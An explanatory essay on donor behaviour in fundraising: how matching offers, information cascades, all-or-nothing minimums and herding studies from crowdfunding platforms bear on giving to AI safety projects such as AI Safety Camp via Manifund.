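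A higher match rate generally doesn't increase donations. According to Levin and colleagues, Dean Karlan and John List found in 2007 that offering a match could increase donations but that the rate made no significant difference. Wealthy donors in Chicago likewise responded no better to a 2:1 match than to a 1:1 match while the offers were open. This suggests that people care more about whether someone is matching their gifts than about the rate.

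A match may also lead people to give sooner without giving more overall. Rondeau and List cite an experiment by Stephan Meier in which a match increased donations at first, but people later gave less to the same cause, and the overall effect was negative.

The Sierra Club appeal raised $1,235 with a $2,500 match, $1,620 with an outright lead gift of the same size, and $1,375 with no lead gift. These differences could be due to chance, but they give a charity no reason to prefer a match.

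With an all-or-nothing minimum, a lead gift and a matching offer can be equivalent. The Sierra Club needed $5,000. If its supporters gave $2,500, the club would get the lead donor's full $2,500 under either offer. If they gave less, they would get their money back and the programme wouldn't grow. The promise to double each donation made the match sound more generous, but a donor's money could achieve the same under either offer.

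### When the matcher would have given anyway

A match is misleading if the matcher plans to give the full amount regardless of what others give. A donor who gives $100 then thinks she has added $200 to the project's funding, when she has added only $100. The same happens if the match has a limit that other donors would have reached without her.

Even a real match may be worth less than it sounds, because the matcher can spend unclaimed money on something else. For a donor who wants to help the field as a whole, each matched dollar does as much good as

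1 + *c* × (1 − *w*)

unmatched dollars, where *c* is the chance that her dollar brings the project a matching dollar it wouldn't otherwise have received, and *w* is the value of that dollar's next best use compared with its value to the project. If *c* is 40% and *w* is 75%, her dollar does as much good as $1.10 without a match, whereas a 1:1 offer suggests $2.

A donor can learn a lot by asking the matcher what will happen to any unclaimed money. If it will go to the project anyway, the charity could announce it as an outright gift, which would be more honest and would probably raise at least as much. A match makes more sense when the funder really will withhold unmatched money, for example because it wants evidence that other people value the project. Jaan Tallinn's conditional $10 million for Lightcone Commons was such an offer.

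### AI Safety Camp's match

AI Safety Camp told donors to its 12th edition that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match every dollar until March 31, 2026, with up to $50,000 in matching funds remaining. To claim the match, donors had to email the camp a receipt for their Manifund donation and agree to let the Survival and Flourishing Fund contact them to confirm that they were eligible.

These checks suggest the match was real, since a fund that meant to pay in full anyway would have little reason to look at receipts. The camp didn't say in its appeal what the fund would do with unclaimed money. That money probably would have gone to other AI safety projects, because the fund gives away tens of millions of dollars a year.

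The value of the match therefore depended on what the donor wanted. Suppose there was an 80% chance that her dollar would bring the camp another dollar it wouldn't otherwise have received. If she cared only about the camp, giving $1 was like giving $1.80. If she cared about AI safety in general and thought the fund's other grants were 90% as good, it was like giving $1.08. In that case, she should choose between the camp and other projects almost as if there were no match.

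The match also made it more important for the camp to reach its $20,000 minimum. Donors needed a receipt to claim the match, so pledges that Manifund returned would presumably not have been matched. With pledges at $19,000, another $1,000 could have secured $20,000 from donors and, if all of them were eligible, $20,000 from the fund.

A donor could also take the match as a sign that the fund's evaluators thought well of the camp. The appeal opened with praise from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said that if he were going to back a programme for bringing people into the field, he would start with this one. Mowshowitz was also one of the fund's evaluators in 2025. If he helped decide to offer the match, a donor who treated the match and his praise as independent opinions would have counted his view twice.

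## Information cascades and how a minimum changes them

A donor who finds a project hard to judge may reasonably treat earlier pledges as evidence that it is good. But if the donors before her did the same, their pledges contain much less evidence than they seem to. This can lead to an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their private signals (what each knows about the project that others can't see) and copy those before them. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed the same independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

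### How two donors can decide for everyone

Suppose donors visit a project's page one at a time. The project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each donor's signal is right with probability *a*. Each donor can see what earlier donors did, but not their signals. She pledges if she thinks the project is probably good, declines if she thinks it is probably bad, and tosses a coin if the chances look equal.

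Let *a* be 0.7, and suppose the project is good. Ana goes first and has only her own signal, so she pledges 70% of the time. Ben can work out Ana's signal from her choice. If his signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If Ana and Ben both pledge, Chloe, the third donor, will pledge even if her signal is bad. Ana's good signal cancels Chloe's bad one, so Ben's pledge is the only evidence left. He may have tossed a coin, but he is more likely to have pledged if the project is good, so Chloe puts the chance that it is good at 57%. The fourth donor knows that Chloe would have pledged with either signal, so he learns nothing from her pledge and is in the same position as she was. He pledges too, and so does everyone after him. If Ana and Ben both decline, a cascade of rejection starts in the same way.

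| After two donors | Formula if the project is good | Probability when *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both have pledged | *a*(1 + *a*) ÷ 2 | 59.5% |
| Neither has pledged | (1 − *a*)(2 − *a*) ÷ 2 | 19.5% |
| One has pledged | *a*(1 − *a*) | 21% |

If only one of them pledges, their signals cancel out and Chloe starts again from where Ana began. Each pair of donors therefore has a 79% chance of starting a cascade, and the chance that it is the right one is

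0.595 ÷ 0.79 = 75.3%

The other 24.7% of the time, donors settle on rejecting a good project, and they settle on supporting a bad one just as often. By the tenth donor, the chance that no cascade has started is about 0.04%.

A long line of donors therefore does little better than Ana, who is right 70% of the time on her own. If 25 donors shared their signals and followed the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. Better signals help but don't solve the problem. Donors settle on the right choice 63% of the time when *a* is 0.6 and 94% when it is 0.9.

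A cascade is also easy to break because it is based on so little evidence. Suppose 50 people have pledged because Ana and Ben did, and then somebody publishes a bad signal. The next donor should go back to following her own signal, since the 50 pledges gave her no new information. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why fads can end suddenly. They also point out that if people could see each other's signals as well as their actions, a long enough run of contrary signals would always change their behaviour. A regrantor can therefore give later donors some protection against a cascade by publishing her reasons instead of only pledging.

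### What a minimum changes

*Information Cascades and Threshold Implementation* (Cong and Xiao, 2023) adds an all-or-nothing minimum to this model, so a donor has to think about the people who come after her as well as those who came before.

Suppose three donors consider a project that needs two pledges of $6,000 each. The project is worth $10,000 to each donor who pays if it is good, and nothing if it is bad. Donors who don't pay get nothing either way. Paying is therefore worthwhile only for a donor who is at least 60% sure the project is good. Signals are still right 70% of the time.

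Ana has a bad signal and declines. Ben has a good signal, which cancels hers out, so he thinks the project has a 50% chance of being good. Without a minimum, he would pay $6,000 for something worth $5,000 on average, so he declines. He would also have declined with a bad signal, so Chloe learns nothing from him and declines too, continuing a cascade of rejection that began with Ana's refusal.

With a minimum of two pledges, Ben pays only if Chloe also pledges, and she will pledge only if her signal is good. In that case there are two good signals and one bad one, so the project has a 70% chance of being good, and Ben pays $6,000 for something worth $7,000 on average. If her signal is bad, he gets his money back. Given what Ben knows, the two outcomes are equally likely, so his expected gain from pledging is $500. Cong and Xiao call a donor in Chloe's position a gatekeeper. Ben can safely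 leave the decision to her because she knows more than he does.

Ben still wouldn't pledge if his own signal were bad. If he did, Chloe would assume his signal was good, and if hers was good too, she would complete the minimum, thinking the chance of a good project was 70% when it was really 30%. Ben would then pay $6,000 for something worth $3,000 on average. This is why later donors in the model can still learn something from early pledges.

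| Chance of getting at least two pledges | Good project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 64% | 15% |
| Minimum of two pledges | 78% | 22% |

In this example, the minimum helps both good and bad projects, but it helps good ones more. Bad projects benefit partly because cascades of support can still happen. If Ana and Ben both pledge, Chloe will pledge even if her own signal is bad.

Cascades of rejection can also return when a project is one pledge short, because the next pledge would meet the minimum and later donors could no longer protect whoever made it from a mistake. Suppose Ana declines, Ben pledges and Chloe declines. Even if a fourth donor, Dan, has a good signal, he is only 50% sure that the project is good, so he declines. Anyone who came later would do the same.

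A founder can avoid this by setting a higher minimum, usually a little over half of the donors who will consider the project. In one of Cong and Xiao's examples, 40 donors need to be 97% sure, and the best minimum is 22 pledges. If 22 donors pledge and 18 decline, there are four more good signals than bad ones, which is just enough to make them 97% sure.

Donors on a real page can also wait. Cong and Xiao show that the same pattern can still hold, in which donors with good signals pledge at once and those with bad signals wait as long as they can. Waiting then reveals a bad signal as clearly as declining does. But the pattern depends on pledges costing almost nothing until the project reaches its minimum. In the model, a donor with a good signal pledges even after 20 refusals, since she can only gain. A real donor would be tying up her money, so she would probably give up on the project.

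### When donors can't see each other's pledges

*The Crowdfunding Game* (Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky, 2017) studied donors who all decide at the same time. A later version, *The One-Shot Crowdfunding Game* (2018), suggests that this describes the end of a campaign, when most backers who don't know the founder make their pledges.

Each donor who pledges gains 1 if the project goes ahead and is good, and loses 1 if it goes ahead and is bad. Donors with good signals always pledge. If all donors with bad signals stayed out and there were many donors, a bad project would almost never reach a minimum of, say, half of them. But then any donor with a bad signal could pledge at almost no risk, relying on the others to stop a bad project. If they all did that, every project would reach its minimum, and the minimum would no longer protect anyone.

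In equilibrium, donors with bad signals pledge with a probability between these extremes. In a very large crowd, it is

λ = (*m* − (1 − *a*)) ÷ *a*

where *m* is the minimum as a share of all donors. (If *m* is below 1 − *a*, they never pledge.) When signals are right 70% of the time, 29% of donors with bad signals pledge if the minimum is half the crowd, and 71% do if it is four fifths.

The formula comes from counting the pledges to a bad project. A share 1 − *a* of donors get misleading good signals and pledge. The remaining share *a* get bad signals, and a fraction λ of them pledge too. The formula makes the total exactly *m*, so a bad project always ends up close to its minimum. If the founder raises the minimum, more donors with bad signals feel safe enough to pledge, which cancels out the effect of the higher minimum.

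Whether a bad project reaches its minimum is then partly luck. A donor with a bad signal thinks there is a 30% chance that the project is good, in which case it will almost certainly reach its minimum. Pledging and declining are equally attractive to this donor only if the 30% chance of a gain equals the 70% chance that the project is bad multiplied by the chance that a bad project reaches its minimum. A bad project must therefore reach its minimum 30 ÷ 70, or 43%, of the time. The crowd makes the right decision about all the good projects and 57% of the bad ones, or 79% overall. No minimum can do better than this in a very large crowd, whereas a majority vote in which everyone followed their own signal would be right almost every time.

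Smaller groups can do better. Arieli and colleagues calculated how often groups of different sizes make the right decision when signals are right 75% of the time.

| Donors | Minimum of one third | Minimum of half | Minimum of nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.9% | 88.3% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 88.6% | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| 100 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

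In a group of five with a minimum of three, a donor with a bad signal nearly always stays out because her pledge could well be the one that gets a bad project funded. In a group of 1,000, her pledge hardly matters, so she is more willing to rely on everyone else. A small group does badly only when nearly everyone has to pledge, because one or two donors who wrongly doubt a good project can then stop it.

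### Why the models disagree about large crowds

Cong and Xiao are much more optimistic about very large crowds, in which they find that mistakes disappear. This is mainly because they let the founder choose the price of a pledge as well as the minimum. With a huge crowd, she charges almost as much as a good project is worth. Donors then pledge only if they are nearly certain the project is good, so many of them reveal their signals before anyone starts copying.

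If the price is fixed instead, both models can give the same result. The table shows how often a very large crowd funds a bad project when signals are right 70% of the time and the founder has chosen a suitable minimum. The crowd funds good projects almost every time.

| How sure donors must be | Bad projects that get funding |
|---|---|
| 50% | 43% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 84% | 8% |
| 97% | 1.4% |

A charitable project doesn't have a price in this sense. A donor gives up the good her money could do elsewhere, so how sure she needs to be depends on her other options. If she knows of several other strong projects, she should demand more evidence than someone who would otherwise leave the money in the bank. An AI safety founder can't change how sure donors need to be by choosing a different minimum, so she can't get the near-perfect selection that Cong and Xiao describe, however many people visit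 her page.

### When early donors leave the decision to others

Ben's pledge was informative because all the donors had equally accurate signals. In *Mutual Insurance and Delegation in Sequential Fundraising*, Ban and Koren (2021) let accuracy vary, and each donor knows how accurate her own signal is but not how accurate the others' are. In one example, a project needs three pledges from five donors, whose signals are between 65% and 80% accurate. Each donor would gain as much from funding a good project as she would lose from funding a bad one, so she needs to be only 50% sure that the project is good.

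If the project starts with an even chance of being good, the first donor declines only if she has a bad signal that is more than about 70% accurate, so roughly a third of donors with bad signals would pledge in her position. If the project starts with a two-thirds chance of being good, she pledges whatever her signal is, and nobody learns anything from her pledge. When the project needs four pledges from six donors, the first two donors pledge regardless of their signals. Ban and Koren call this delegation, because early donors leave the decision to later ones.

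Early pledges may not reflect what early donors think of a project. In Vesterlund's theory, a large lead gift is convincing because a donor wouldn't risk so much money without having found the project to be good. A refundable pledge of the same size is less convincing, because the donor may be counting on others to stop the project if it is bad.

Donors delegate only if they trust later donors. In Ban and Koren's examples with evenly spread accuracies, nobody delegates if later donors might know nothing. Their general results mostly cover projects that need every donor to pledge. For other projects, they rely on worked examples and an unproved conjecture.

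They do confirm that a minimum makes cascades of rejection much less likely. If the best-informed donors have signals that are 80% accurate and the project needs only one more pledge, everyone stops pledging once the chance that the project is good falls to 20%. If it needs three more, they don't stop until the chance falls below 2%.

### An experiment with balls and urns

Amir, Hoter and Koren (2025), in *Strategic Behavior in Crowdfunding*, tested the simultaneous model online with 1,368 people, including 168 in a pilot. Each person in the main experiment belonged to a group of five or 25 and made one decision. An urn contained red and blue balls, with either 55% or 85% in the majority colour. Each person privately drew one ball as their signal.

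Some groups voted on which colour was in the majority, and each member won or lost 84 tokens depending on whether the group was right. In the crowdfunding groups, the researchers named a colour and each member could bet 84 tokens that it was in the majority. The bets counted only if at least 50% of the group bet, or 80% in some groups. Nobody could see anyone else's choice. Amir and colleagues had 1,081 participants after removing people who rushed or failed attention checks.

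The table gives their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of 2 means the odds doubled. The percentages are for groups of five.

| Change | What people did | Before | After | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From voting to crowdfunding with a 50% minimum | Followed their signal | 87% | 49% | 0.139 |
| Signal accuracy from 55% to 85% | Held back despite a good signal | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.414 |
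| Signal accuracy from 55% to 85% | Pledged despite a bad signal | 87% | 94% | 2.532 |
| Minimum from 50% to 80% | Held back despite a good signal | 3.4% | 10.2% | 3.251 |
| Minimum from 50% to 80% | Pledged despite a bad signal | 87% | 88% | 1.066 |

People followed their signals much less in crowdfunding than in voting, because nearly everyone pledged regardless of the signal they had drawn. Amir and colleagues think most of them were acting strategically. As the theory predicts, people with bad signals pledged more often when signals were more accurate, perhaps because they trusted the rest of the group to stop a bad project. People who simply liked to bet would have pledged less often when a bad signal was more reliable.

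But the theory poorly predicts how many people pledged. With 55% accuracy, a group of five and a 50% minimum, it predicts that about 3% of people with bad signals would pledge, but 87% did. The evidence about accuracy is also weaker than it looks. The statistical model behind it did not fit significantly better than one without accuracy, group size and the minimum (*p* = 0.148). The analyses of good and bad signals also cover 952 people, although only about 800 were in the crowdfunding groups, which Amir and colleagues don't explain.

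The effect of a higher minimum on people with good signals contradicts the theory. An 80% minimum should have reassured them, since more people would have to make the same mistake for a bad project to be funded. Instead, the share who held back tripled, though the increase was only about seven percentage points. Amir and colleagues suggest that people found the higher minimum confusing, or gave too much weight to the small chance of a loss. A high minimum may therefore not reassure donors who already like a founder's project.

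Because so many people pledged, the minimum did almost nothing to stop bad projects. When signals were 85% accurate, voting groups were right at least 95% of the time, while crowdfunding groups were right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Each version had only four groups of 25, but the 20 groups of five gave the same result. Amir and colleagues conclude that crowdfunding may beat voting when signals are poor, but their own estimates for that case put crowdfunding at about 50% and voting at 57%.

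The participants spent about three minutes on the task and risked very little money. An AI safety donor pledging $5,000 under her own name would surely think harder. Still, the experiment shows how a minimum can fail to screen out weak projects when everyone expects somebody else to evaluate them.

### How well the assumptions fit AI safety

A minimum can improve donors' choices even when there are few of them. About 40 individuals gave through Manifund's open call in 2023, whereas Cong and Xiao cite an average of about 300 backers for each fully funded crowdfunding project. Their result for huge crowds is therefore irrelevant to AI safety. But a minimum helps Ben in a group of three, and five or ten donors can choose better than a thousand if the minimum requires about half of the group to give. If each donor had given the 2023 average of $2,400, Matthew Farr would have needed five donors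 to reach his $10,920 minimum.

The protection disappears when one regrantor can pay the whole minimum, because no later donor can then stop the project. It also ends for everyone once the project reaches its minimum. Anyone giving towards the last $70,000 of the goal for AI Safety Camp's 12th edition couldn't rely on a refund. A cascade of rejection could then start as easily as if there had never been a minimum. A founder who sets a low minimum to be safe gives up this protection for most of the money she wants.

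The sequential models also assume that donors can see refusals. Manifund shows who has pledged but not who has looked at a project and left. Cong and Xiao think that backers can roughly judge how many people have declined from how much of the campaign has passed. That may work on Kickstarter, but a small AI safety project may have hardly any pledges halfway through its campaign because almost nobody has seen it. Donors may then wrongly conclude that others have rejected it.

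Shared signals are a more serious problem. All of these models assume donors make their mistakes independently, but AI safety donors often read the same posts and ask the same experts. Suppose Ana and Ben both pledge in the example with $6,000 pledges, and Chloe has a bad signal. If Ana's and Ben's signals are independent, there are two good signals against one bad one, so Chloe is 70% sure and should pledge. If they both relied on the same expert, there is only one good signal, so she should be 50% sure and decline. If she doesn't know about the expert, she will pay $6,000 for something worth only $5,000 on average.

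Donors can also solve this problem by telling each other what evidence they have and where it came from. Chloe would then know how many separate signals there were. If donors share only whether they plan to pledge, they are no better off than strangers watching a running total, and may be worse off if they trust each other more than strangers would.

Unequal budgets make pledges harder to interpret. In an example from Cong and Xiao, a project needs $10,100 and has raised $9,000, but so many people have declined that donors need several more good signals before paying is worthwhile. A rich donor with a good signal can give $1,000 or $300, and the others can afford only $300. If she gives $1,000, the next pledge will reach the minimum, but the next donor won't be confident enough to make it even with a good signal, so the campaign stalls. If she gives $300, the project will need three more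 pledges of that size, and by the third there may be enough good signals to justify funding the project.

A small pledge from a rich donor might therefore mean that she likes the project but wants others to judge it before the money is final, or that she doesn't like it much. Later donors can't tell which from the amount alone, so they can't assume that a pledge reveals a good signal.

Refusals also become harder to interpret, because safety research benefits people who don't pay for it. If Ana has already pledged, Ben may decline despite a good signal because he hopes to free-ride on a pledge from Chloe. Chloe might then wrongly conclude that his signal was bad. In AI safety, Ben may also have declined because he expects a large fund to pay or prefers another project. Donors should therefore treat a refusal as weaker evidence of a bad signal than it is in the models.

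Ban and Koren also consider a version in which everyone gains from a good project and loses from a bad one, whether or not they supported it. When the project needs everybody's support, early participants still rely on later ones to stop it if it is bad. But when it needs only some of the donors, someone who declines can still be harmed. If Chloe has good reason to think that an AI safety project is dangerous, keeping her $6,000 won't protect her from it, so she has to tell the other donors.

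## Does early support cause later support?

In the cascade models, a visible pledge changes what the next donor does. Fundraising records seem consistent with this, because campaigns that start well usually finish well. *Herding in equity crowdfunding* (Åstebro, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Seedrs, a British site where people buy shares in start-ups, successful campaigns raised an average of 75% of their minimum in the first week, while failed ones raised 8%. *It's never too late* (Crosetto and Regner, 2018) cites a computer program that predicts whether a campaign will succeed with more than 85% accuracy when only 15% of the campaign has passed.

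But good projects attract money both early and late, so these patterns would appear even if donors never looked at each other's pledges. Suppose half of all projects are good, and each visitor, ignoring what others gave, gives to a good project 60% of the time and to a bad one 20% of the time. If the first visitor gives, the project is probably good, and the second visitor gives 50% of the time. If the first visitor doesn't give, the second gives only 33% of the time. The second visitor is 1.5 times as likely to give when the first one did, even though the first pledge had no effect on the second.

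Even when one pledge does cause another, it can do so in several ways. Suppose a regrantor pledges $5,000 to a project on Monday, and three more donors have pledged by Friday. They may have copied her without thinking about what she knew. They may have inferred from the size of her pledge that she had favorable private information about the project. Or her pledge may have brought the total close to the minimum, and people like to finish things. On Kickstarter, projects took nearly two and a half times as long to go from 100% to 105% of their minimum as from 95% to 100%, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's account of research by Dai and Zhang.

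Or all four donors may have read the same blog post on Sunday, in which case her pledge didn't cause the others. Shared news is the hardest problem for researchers because, like influence, it makes pledges arrive in bunches.

Whether funders copy earlier pledges or learn from them matters for the quality of the projects that get funded. Funders who learn should respond more to a pledge from an expert, and hardly at all if they already know the project well, while those who copy will follow a non-expert as readily as an expert.

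### Gifts by lottery

The best way to rule out shared news is to choose the early winners at random. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues did this in 2014, and Healy (2014) quotes their main results in *success breeds success up to a point*. The researchers took 200 new Kickstarter projects that had raised nothing and gave 100 of them, chosen at random, a small percentage of their minimum. Of the projects that received a gift, 70% later attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. With 100 projects in each group, the true difference is probably between 18 and 44 percentage points.

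Projects with a gift received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the others. Most of this difference came from projects that would otherwise have attracted no later donors. Among projects that attracted at least one later donor, the average was about 3.6 donations with a gift and 2.8 without.

The team then tested whether larger gifts worked better, using projects that needed $5,000 or less.

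| What the researchers gave | Projects that attracted another donor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| 1% of the minimum, from one donor | 74% |
| 4% of the minimum, from four donors | 87% |

The first donor added 42 percentage points. Three more donors added only another 13, which could be due to chance. A gift of 1% leaves a project about as far from its minimum as before, so people's greater willingness to give when a goal is close can't explain the first increase.

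The small gain from larger gifts is partly a result of how the team measured success. Once 74% of projects have another donor, there isn't much room for improvement. The share left without another donor fell from 68% to 26% with one initial donor, and to half that, 13%, with four. Larger gifts may therefore have been more useful than they look, though they clearly didn't bring four times the benefit.

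Van de Rijt's team ran similar experiments on three other websites. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a University College London news release, gives the results.

| Website | What the researchers gave at random | What they counted afterwards | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | A donation | Another donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | A "very helpful" rating for a product review | "Very helpful" ratings | 77% | 90% |
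| Wikipedia | An award for a productive editor | Another award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | Twelve signatures on a petition | Another signature | 52% | 66% |

Of these settings, Wikipedia is the most like AI safety, because its leading editors can look at each other's work and often know each other by reputation. It also had the smallest effect, and part of that effect may have come from awards encouraging some editors to work harder and so earn the next one. A donor who can judge a project for herself may respond less to other people's approval than a stranger on Kickstarter does.

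A project can also attract another donor and still be far short of its minimum. The Kickstarter gifts brought in about 1.4 extra donations each. On Startnext, the German crowdfunding site, the average pledge is about €61, so 1.4 extra pledges would be worth roughly €84, compared with an average minimum of about €6,200. In *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (Yong, 2014), the sociologist Duncan Watts says the websites in the study were "rather simple and special" compared with the systems people care about most.

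It is also unclear why the Kickstarter gifts worked. Later donors may have copied or learned from the first donor. If Kickstarter displayed projects more prominently once they had a backer, the gifts could also have worked by bringing in more visitors.

### When a small gift does harm

Another experiment from 2014 found that a small first gift can hurt a project's fundraising. Koning and Model gave $5, $40 or nothing to new projects on DonorsChoose, an American site for donations to schools. According to Crosetto and Regner's summary, projects given $40 did better than those given nothing, but projects given $5 did worse. Åstebro and colleagues cite a later experiment, by Zaggl and Block, in which small first contributions also reduced the chance of reaching the minimum.

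This is hard to reconcile with the Kickstarter experiment, where a gift of 1% of the minimum was at most $50 and often must have been much less. The researchers may have measured different things. A $5 gift might attract one more small donor and still put off the larger donors a project needs to reach its minimum. It suggests that somebody looked at the project and thought it was worth only $5, whereas a page with no gifts may just be new. List and Lucking-Reiley had the same worry about very small amounts of seed money.

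### Four hundred petitions

In the 2014 petition experiment, petitions with twelve extra signatures went on to collect an average of 2.32 more signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016), with twice as many petitions and more signatures.

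This time they wrote the petitions themselves. All 400 were requests for an American state government to reduce economic inequality, and differed only in the state, the proposed tax and whether the argument was moral or economic. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from a group of 60 students and staff who agreed with the petitions.

The design also ruled out attention as an explanation. Even 59 signatures were too few to get a petition onto Change.org's home page or its list of popular petitions, so a higher signature count changed the number visitors saw but did not bring more visitors.

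| Signatures at the start | Average later signatures | Average from people who signed only one petition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

The middle column shows no clear effect. Most of the later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321 and presumably paid little attention to the totals. Among people who signed only one petition, support rose steadily with the number of signatures at the start, and this is unlikely to be due to chance.

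But the effect is tiny. Van de Rijt and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 signatures to attract one more. They add that the effect would very likely be stronger if people saw the names of friends, and that popular petitions in real life also reach more people.

Every petition in this experiment started with at least one signature, so the results are consistent with those from Kickstarter, where the first donor made a big difference and the next three made a much smaller one. Signing a petition is also free, so people have little reason to look for evidence first. Someone about to give $5,000 has much more reason to find out what other donors know.

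### How lenders read each other

Prosper, an American website where people lend money to strangers, let researchers separate learning from copying. Many lenders share each loan, and they can see how much others have already offered. In *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets* (2012), Zhang and Liu tracked loan requests as the money came in. Zhang gives the sample size as 49,693 requests in the Boston Fed's *The Wisdom of Crowdfunding*.

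Loan requests that had already attracted a lot of money tended to attract more. This was true even after Zhang and Liu allowed for lasting differences between borrowers that lenders could see but the researchers could not, and for the fact that a loan is more likely to go ahead when other people have offered money.

According to Cision's *Juanjuan Zhang on microlending websites*, when two requests were equally popular, lenders tended to favour the borrower with the worse credit rating. This makes sense if they were learning from other lenders' choices; if they were only copying, they should have treated both requests the same way. A borrower with an excellent rating attracts money because of the rating, so lenders learn little from her popularity. When a borrower with a poor rating is just as popular, other lenders have probably seen something good about her that the rating doesn't capture.

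An AI safety donor can reason in the same way. Suppose a former OpenAI researcher and an unknown founder have each raised $20,000 for a project. The researcher's reputation may explain most of her pledges. The unknown founder's donors must have had another reason to give, such as having read her proposal carefully or worked with her. If the two proposals look equally good, the unknown founder's $20,000 is stronger evidence that her project is good.

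Early support could also mean that an applicant's donors are her friends. On Prosper, lenders eventually learn whether they were right, because they see whether borrowers repay. Crosetto and Regner note that studies of lending sites generally find that loans that attracted a herd performed well. AI safety donors rarely get such clear feedback, so they have less chance to learn whose judgement to follow.

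### Investors who react to a stranger's refund

A lender's offer might still follow another because both lenders had heard the same news. The Seedrs study deals with this more directly. Åstebro and colleagues had records of 69,699 pledges to 710 all-or-nothing campaigns between 2012 and 2016. The average minimum was about £174,000, the average pledge was £1,202, and about a third of the campaigns succeeded.

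They looked for pledges that were large for reasons unrelated to the project. Suppose an investor pledges £2,000 to a campaign that fails. She gets her money back and uses it to make a larger pledge to the next campaign she likes. Other investors see the large pledge but don't know about the refund. If they then pledge more, it is probably not because of the project's quality or news they all shared.

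They did pledge more. Åstebro and colleagues say that when one pledge is twice as large, the next is 10.6% larger, but their equation gives about 7.6%, or £92 on an average pledge. Few pledges came from people with a recent refund, so the margin of error is wide, and the effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice that size. A second method, based on the past habits of anonymous investors, gives a similar estimate with a much smaller margin of error.

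The effect is too small to decide whether a campaign succeeds, since an extra £92 is about 0.05% of the average minimum. The effect also fades quickly, and that of the pledge before last is not clearly different from zero. Pledges became smaller and less frequent when nobody had given for a while.

The economists conclude that investors learned rationally from one another rather than blindly following the herd. The refund test shows that even rational investors can be wrong, since they treated a pledge as good news when it was large only because another project had failed. People who simply copied the last pledge would have behaved in much the same way, so the evidence for learning is weaker here than on Prosper.

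### How good projects fail when everyone is rational

Good projects can still go unfunded when investors learn from each other. Åstebro and colleagues show this with a model in which, as on Manifund, investors can see every pledge but not who visited the page and left. A sensible investor therefore treats a few days without pledges as mildly bad news.

In the main example, a project has a 20% chance of being good. About 24 investors visit during the campaign, and each can pledge one or two units of money. Some visitors to a bad project learn for certain that it is bad. The table shows how often projects reach different funding minimums.

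| Minimum, in units | Good projects that succeed | Bad projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 64% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 72% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 74% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 26% | less than 0.1% |

The crowd rejects almost all bad projects, but it also rejects at least a quarter of the good ones. If investors could see each other's signals, they would fund almost every good project and almost no bad ones. A good project usually fails because its first few visitors happened to have weak signals, or because hardly anyone came, and later visitors took the slow start as a warning.

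In this model, good projects do worse when the minimum is very low, because investors have less protection and hesitate, or very high, because 24 visitors can't easily supply the money. Between these extremes, the minimum makes less difference, and good projects succeed 64% to 74% of the time.

These percentages come from the model, not from Seedrs, where nobody knows which of the 467 failed campaigns were good. The exact figures depend on the numbers the economists chose.

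### Late successes on Startnext

If early support were decisive, projects with weak starts would almost always fail. Crosetto and Regner checked this using every pledge made on Startnext from the platform's launch in October 2010 to February 2014. Of the 2,254 projects that began raising money, 1,139 reached their funding minimum.

With a quarter of the time left, the average successful project had raised 69.5% of its minimum. Crosetto and Regner found that 55% of the projects that eventually succeeded had raised less than that at this point.

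| Position with a quarter of the time left | Projects | Reached their minimum |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 points behind | 1,309 | 19% |
| 10 to 30 points behind | 283 | 87% |
| Up to 10 points behind | 139 | 94% |
| On track or ahead | 523 | 99% |

Crosetto and Regner give a more hopeful figure of 39% for the projects furthest behind, but they exclude 674 projects that never raised more than 10% of their minimum. A donor looking at the page with a quarter of the time left couldn't have known which projects those would be. With them included, a very weak start is a bad sign, but a project only moderately behind still has an excellent chance of success.

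The projects that recovered from the weakest starts usually did so with help from a few generous donors. The average pledge to these projects rose from €53 to €177 in the last quarter of the campaign, while the number of donors stayed low. Interviews with Startnext's staff and answers from founders suggest that the founders' own outreach contributed a lot to these recoveries. This pattern would be familiar in AI safety, where a founder who is short of money in the last week can write to a regrantor.

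Crosetto and Regner also found signs of herding at the start and in the final quarter of campaigns. The late pledges are weaker evidence that donors influence each other, since an email from the founder saying that three days are left could bring in ten donors at once, even if none of them noticed the others.

### Founders who pledge to themselves

About a third of founders on Startnext pledge to their own campaigns. Founders made about 10% of first pledges and about 9% of the pledges that took a project over its minimum. If any early pledge could lead others to pledge, founders could attract donors cheaply by pledging to their own campaigns.

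Crosetto and Regner found no evidence that a founder's pledge to her own project made later donors more likely to give, whether she pledged at the start or later on. This seems to contradict the Kickstarter experiment, in which a stranger's gift to randomly chosen projects nearly doubled their chance of attracting another donor.

Donors may have recognised the founder's name and ignored her pledge, as they would if they were learning rather than copying. But founders tended to pledge when their campaigns had gone quiet, after a longer gap than usual, so a self-pledge might have helped a struggling campaign a little and still left it doing no better than average. Founders' first pledges were also smaller than other people's, averaging €32 compared with €47.

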